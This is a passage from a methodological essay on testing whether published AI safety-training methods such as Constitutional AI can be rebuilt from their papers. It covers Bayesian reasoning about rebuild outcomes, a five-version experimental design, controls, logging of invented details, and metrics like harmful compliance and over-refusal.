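| Clean rebuild | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Contaminated rebuild | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
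| Behavior distillation | 80% | 75% | 52% | 44% |
| Clean rebuild on a small model | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |

How informative a success is depends on the ratio of a, the probability of success if the paper is good, to b, the probability of success if it is bad. Clean and contaminated rebuilds have the same a, but the contaminated rebuild has a higher b because closed-model behavior can make up for what a bad paper leaves out. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the paper is good. In a distillation, success depends almost entirely on the closed model's answers, so a and b are nearly equal, though a might be slightly higher because a good paper could help the team choose prompts.

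A clean rebuild can also succeed with an inadequate paper, because the team may fill the gaps itself. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, despite a considerable literature. A scientist at the laboratory that invented the laser told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But Collins allowed that someone could reinvent the laser without reading any of the literature.

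The starting odds also matter. Anthropic described its character training in about a paragraph, so a 50 percent chance that the description is enough may be too high. If someone starts at 20 percent instead, a clean success raises that only to 47 percent.

Statisticians use related calculations to judge replications in other fields, but usually to answer a different question. *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) describes a Bayes factor that compares the possibility that an effect is absent with the possibility that it resembles the original finding. That comparison helps to decide whether a treatment works. A safety method, however, can work inside the lab while outsiders fail to reproduce it because the lab withheld an essential detail.

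### Why failure on a small model is weak evidence

In the last row of the table, a failure lowers the probability only from 50 to 45 percent, because a small model would probably have failed even with an excellent paper. A success on the same model raises it to 71 percent, almost as much as a success on a larger one. Three independent failures would lower it from 50 to 37 percent, but failures on small models are rarely independent because they often share a cause, such as a model that can't write a usable critique.

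Zhang's Llama 3-8B kept repeating its goodbyes, a problem that noisy revisions could have caused no matter how complete Anthropic's paper was. Model family can matter as much as size. Chacón Menke and Tan got good revisions from two Llama-based models and poor ones from Gemma and Qwen, and they suggest that prompts written for each model might narrow the gap. A team that had tried only Qwen could easily have blamed the method for the poor revisions.

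Reproductions in machine learning often fail for reasons unrelated to what the paper disclosed. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents each tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 conference papers. None of the agents was among the strongest available. The best of the four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 14 of the 34 papers that came with code, data and model weights, and on 4 of the 33 that came without code.

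These rates can replace the invented ones. Suppose someone picks one of the two groups with equal probability, gives the agent a paper from it, and reveals only whether the agent succeeded. If the agent succeeded, there is a 77 percent chance that the paper came with all its materials. If it failed, the chance is still 40 percent, because the agent failed on most papers even when it had all the materials.

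People do better, but they also fail for several reasons. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162. He reproduced none of the papers that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to clusters. One success took four and a half years of intermittent work, so a less patient researcher would have recorded it as a failure.

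Missing information was still a common problem. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied what the papers lacked, though Raff notes that a reply could also have motivated him to keep trying. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

A small budget causes the same difficulty as a small model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduces several methods for making models more accurate, one of them with a tenth of the original budget. That run showed no benefit, which the paper treats as evidence about what the method can do with a tenth of the budget, not about the method in general.

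A failed rebuild is informative only if the team shows that its checkpoint could have learned the behavior. If training the same checkpoint on good answers from another source makes it much safer, the model's size doesn't explain the failure.

### Five versions of the model

A good design compares five versions of one checkpoint.

| Version | Training | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched checkpoint | None | How safe the model already was |
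| Full rebuild | The published method | Whether the method works with the team's materials |
| Reduced rebuild | The same method without its distinctive step | Whether that step contributes anything |
| Open answers | The checkpoint's own answers, or an open teacher's | Whether a simpler method does as well |
| Closed answers | Answers from the lab's model | What API access provides, and whether the checkpoint can learn the behavior |

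The distinctive step is what sets the lab's method apart from ordinary fine-tuning. In Constitutional AI, it is the written principles. In the reduced rebuild, the team would still ask the model to improve its draft, but without giving it a principle to apply. For deliberative alignment, the model would write its reasoning without seeing the safety rules, and the judge wouldn't see them either. For Claude's character training, the model would rank its answers by general quality instead of by how well they fit the traits. In each case the team should keep the rest of the procedure, because removing a whole stage would also reduce the amount of training.

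Training a model on its own ordinary answers shows what fine-tuning does when it teaches almost nothing new. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using two sets of harmless questions. The model was much safer after training on its own answers than after training on the datasets' original answers. The new content, rather than the process of fine-tuning, therefore seems to have caused most of the loss of safety.

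Training on the model's own refusals, or on an open teacher's, provides an alternative to compare with the lab's method. If a plain instruction to refuse produces equally good training data, a long constitution may be unnecessary for that result. A team with enough resources should train one model for each purpose. *ThinkSafe* is a partial example of this design. It does not include a model trained on a closed model's answers, and its main baselines also differ in their data and training objectives.

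If the lab's terms forbid training on its model's answers, the team needs the lab's permission to use them. A team that can't get permission should report that it didn't run this version of the experiment. Training on an open model's answers instead can show whether the checkpoint can learn safer behavior, but not how much answers from the lab's API would have helped.

### What to hold constant

All the trained versions should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of examples and approximate number of tokens. If the team can afford only 5,000 closed-model answers, it should use the same 5,000 prompts for every version. Filtering can make the training sets unequal, because it may remove far more examples from one source than from another. The team can train on only the prompts for which every source produced an acceptable answer, but this may remove the hardest prompts.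 The team should report how many prompts it dropped.

A learning rate that suits short refusals may be wrong for long reasoning traces, so using the same rate for every version could favor one of them. It is fairer to try the same small set of training settings on each version and choose the best for each using prompts that aren't in the final test.

The same judge should grade every version, preferably along with a second judge from a different developer. People should label a sample that includes answers from every version, since a judge can be accurate on one style of refusal and poor on another. It helps to use an open judge and save all the answers, because companies retire their closed models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge when it retrained a method called FLAME. FLAME's claimed gain in accuracy held up, but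 the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness did not. The replacements make that second result harder to interpret.

Every version also needs several training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests and the model from another fulfilled 82 percent. A team that trained each version only once could mistake a nine-point difference like this for the effect of a written principle.

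The team should define success before it sees any results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues set one target result, a tolerance and a computing budget for each paper in advance. They chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim, which is sensible for a rebuild with little money. For Constitutional AI, a team might require the full rebuild to comply with at least 10 percent fewer of the unseen attacks than the reduced rebuild, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests.

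### A log of what the team had to invent

Anyone rebuilding a method from a paper has to make decisions that the paper doesn't settle. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, checked 23 machine learning papers against 8,921 requirements for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4 percent of the requirements, and missing hyperparameters accounted for 26.2 percent of the gaps.

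The team should therefore log every detail it had to supply. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* marks each component of a reproduction as faithful, substituted or partial, and "invented" would be a useful fourth mark. Each entry should record what the paper says, what the team did, where it got the idea and which alternatives it tried. A log of Hugging Face's rebuild, for example, would have an entry for the sample critiques and revisions that its team wrote.

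The log should also record any advice from the lab. If an employee suggests a learning rate by email and the reproduction succeeds, the result shows that the paper and the email together were enough. Raff excluded papers by his advisers, coworkers and close friends from his study because he and they knew one another's habits, which could have biased the results.

A team can't easily tell which invented details matter without testing them. The laser builders that Collins studied received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory couldn't machine them that well. Another filed them roughly into shape, a third used pieces of aluminum banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. But one laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that most people considered insignificant. A rebuild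 team can't test every detail, but it can repeat the training with different choices for the two or three it is least sure about.

The log should include failed attempts, because the chance of a lucky success grows with the number of tries. Suppose an inadequate method has a 5 percent chance of passing the team's test by luck. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

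1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

If a paper reports only the last attempt, readers can't tell how many came before it. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), AI agents filling in missing parts of research code did significantly better when allowed several trials. Extra trials are a reasonable way to find bugs, but once the procedure works, the team should freeze it and rerun it with new seeds and a test set it hasn't used.

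Checking intermediate results also prevents wasted runs. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. A team rebuilding Constitutional AI can revise a few hundred drafts before training anything and check whether the first revision removes most of the harm, as it did for Bai and colleagues.

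### What to measure

Four measurements cover the main ways that safety training can succeed or go wrong:

- Harmful compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model helps with. The team should also count incoherent answers, since a broken model can look safe.
- Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines.
- Unseen attacks are jailbreaks from a source that contributed nothing to training, preferably including some that adapt to the model.
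- General ability includes math, knowledge and ordinary helpfulness.

The tests have to be large enough to detect the difference the team cares about. If two versions each comply with about 40 percent of harmful requests, a test with n prompts gives their difference a 95 percent margin of roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

The margin is 43 percentage points with ten prompts, as in Hugging Face's safety test, and 6.5 points with the 440 prompts that Fraser and colleagues used. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both versions the same prompts usually narrows the margin, but differences between training runs widen it.

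A developer may also claim that its method has an effect these tests don't measure. Anthropic said that models trained with its constitution explain their objections, and OpenAI said that its model reasons about specific rules. A rebuild of either method should include a test of that claim, even if a simpler method would give the same refusal rate.

### Reading the pattern of results

What a safer full rebuild shows about the published method depends on how the other versions did. In this invented example, the untouched checkpoint complies with 60 percent of harmful requests, the reduced rebuild, which omits the method's distinctive step, with 25 percent, and the full rebuild with 20 percent. The full rebuild improves on the checkpoint by 40 points, but 35 of those points don't depend on the distinctive step. The team has reproduced a safer model but learned little about that step.

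| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The full rebuild is safer than the untouched, reduced and open-answer versions, without extra over-refusal | The paper, with the team's skill and tools, was enough to get a benefit from the distinctive step |
| The full and reduced rebuilds are equally safe, and both are safer than the untouched checkpoint | The rest of the training caused the improvement, and the distinctive step may be unnecessary |
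| The open-answer version is as safe as the full rebuild | The published method can work, but the checkpoint or an open teacher already had enough knowledge to do as well |
| The full rebuild fails and the closed-answer version succeeds | The checkpoint can learn the behavior, so the problem is probably a missing detail, a poor substitute or a bug |
| All the trained versions fail | The checkpoint, prompts or training setup is probably at fault, and the result says little about the paper |
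| Every trained version refuses more harmful and more harmless requests | The models learned to refuse more often, but not to tell the two kinds of request apart |
| The full rebuild does well on familiar requests and badly on unseen attacks | The model learned the training examples without gaining much general resistance |

The fourth pattern is the best evidence that a lab left out something important, and the team can use its log to decide where to look first. For example, if the team had to invent the judge's instructions, it can try other wordings. If several reasonable versions all fail, it becomes more likely that the paper omitted something.

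The closed-answer version can also fail while the full rebuild succeeds. Training on the closed answers may have damaged the model, as it did the Gemma student of Zhang and colleagues. A method that works from the model's own text might avoid such damage without teaching anything closer to the lab's policy, so this result wouldn't show that the rebuild captured the lab's method unusually well.

The team should judge each of the paper's claims separately. If a rebuild reduces harmful answers but makes the model evasive, it supports one of Anthropic's claims about Constitutional AI but not the other.

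### The objection that only the final behavior matters

Someone choosing a model for a school's homework helper may not care how it learned to refuse. If a distilled model passes the same tests as one trained with a rebuilt method and costs less, the distilled model is the sensible one to deploy. Rebuilding the method does not guarantee a better product.

Tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet, and two models that behave alike on them can differ elsewhere. In an experiment that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, researchers first trained two models on different synthetic documents. One set explained a group of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of those preferences. The models generalized differently, each toward the value in its own documents.

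The reasons a model learns may therefore affect what it does in unfamiliar cases, and a closed model's answers don't always include those reasons. Anthropic reports that demonstrations of good behavior often weren't enough in its training. Its best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others or used fuller descriptions of Claude's character. A project could also collect explanations from a closed model, so this limitation doesn't apply to every form of distillation.

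The cheese experiment also shows why claims about rebuilds need care. A team that starts from another checkpoint doesn't reproduce the lab's earlier training, so its model could generalize differently even if the team follows the published steps exactly. The team needs to test its model on unfamiliar requests whether it copied the behavior or rebuilt the training method.

Knowing the method has practical value that a test score doesn't measure. If the homework helper starts refusing questions about the Holocaust, a team with written principles and a working pipeline can revise a principle and train again. A team that copied a closed model's answers can write its own corrections, but it first has to work out the policy behind the original answers, and by then it may have lost access to the API.

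### The objection that no project is free of closed-model influence

Most recent base models were probably trained on some of ChatGPT's answers, and many open teachers have undisclosed training data, so clean rebuilds may no longer exist. A contaminated rebuild can still provide evidence, depending on how much the contamination helped. If it raises the hypothetical chance of succeeding with an inadequate paper from 20 to 35 percent, a success still makes it 67 percent likely that the paper was enough. A success provides no evidence only if the project would be just as likely to succeed with an inadequate paper as with an adequate one.

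The contamination tests described earlier can help a team estimate ChatGPT's influence on the starting checkpoint, and the five-version design controls for some of it. All five versions start from the same checkpoint, so they share whatever it learned from ChatGPT. If the full rebuild is much safer than the reduced one, this shared influence can't explain the difference alone. It might still have contributed, because a model already trained on thousands of refusals may need only a short principle to produce similar ones. Repeating the two rebuilds with an older base model would help to test this.

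Developers often need only the narrower conclusion. Someone who wants to add safeguards to an open model next month will use current checkpoints, whatever text they were trained on, and wants to know whether the paper is enough when working with those. A historian asking whether the paper was enough in 2022 needs evidence from older materials.

The objection is strongest when an open teacher model writes the safe answers and may itself have been trained on outputs from the lab's model. The full rebuild and the closed model's answers could then share a source, so close agreement between them wouldn't show that the paper gave enough detail to reproduce the method.
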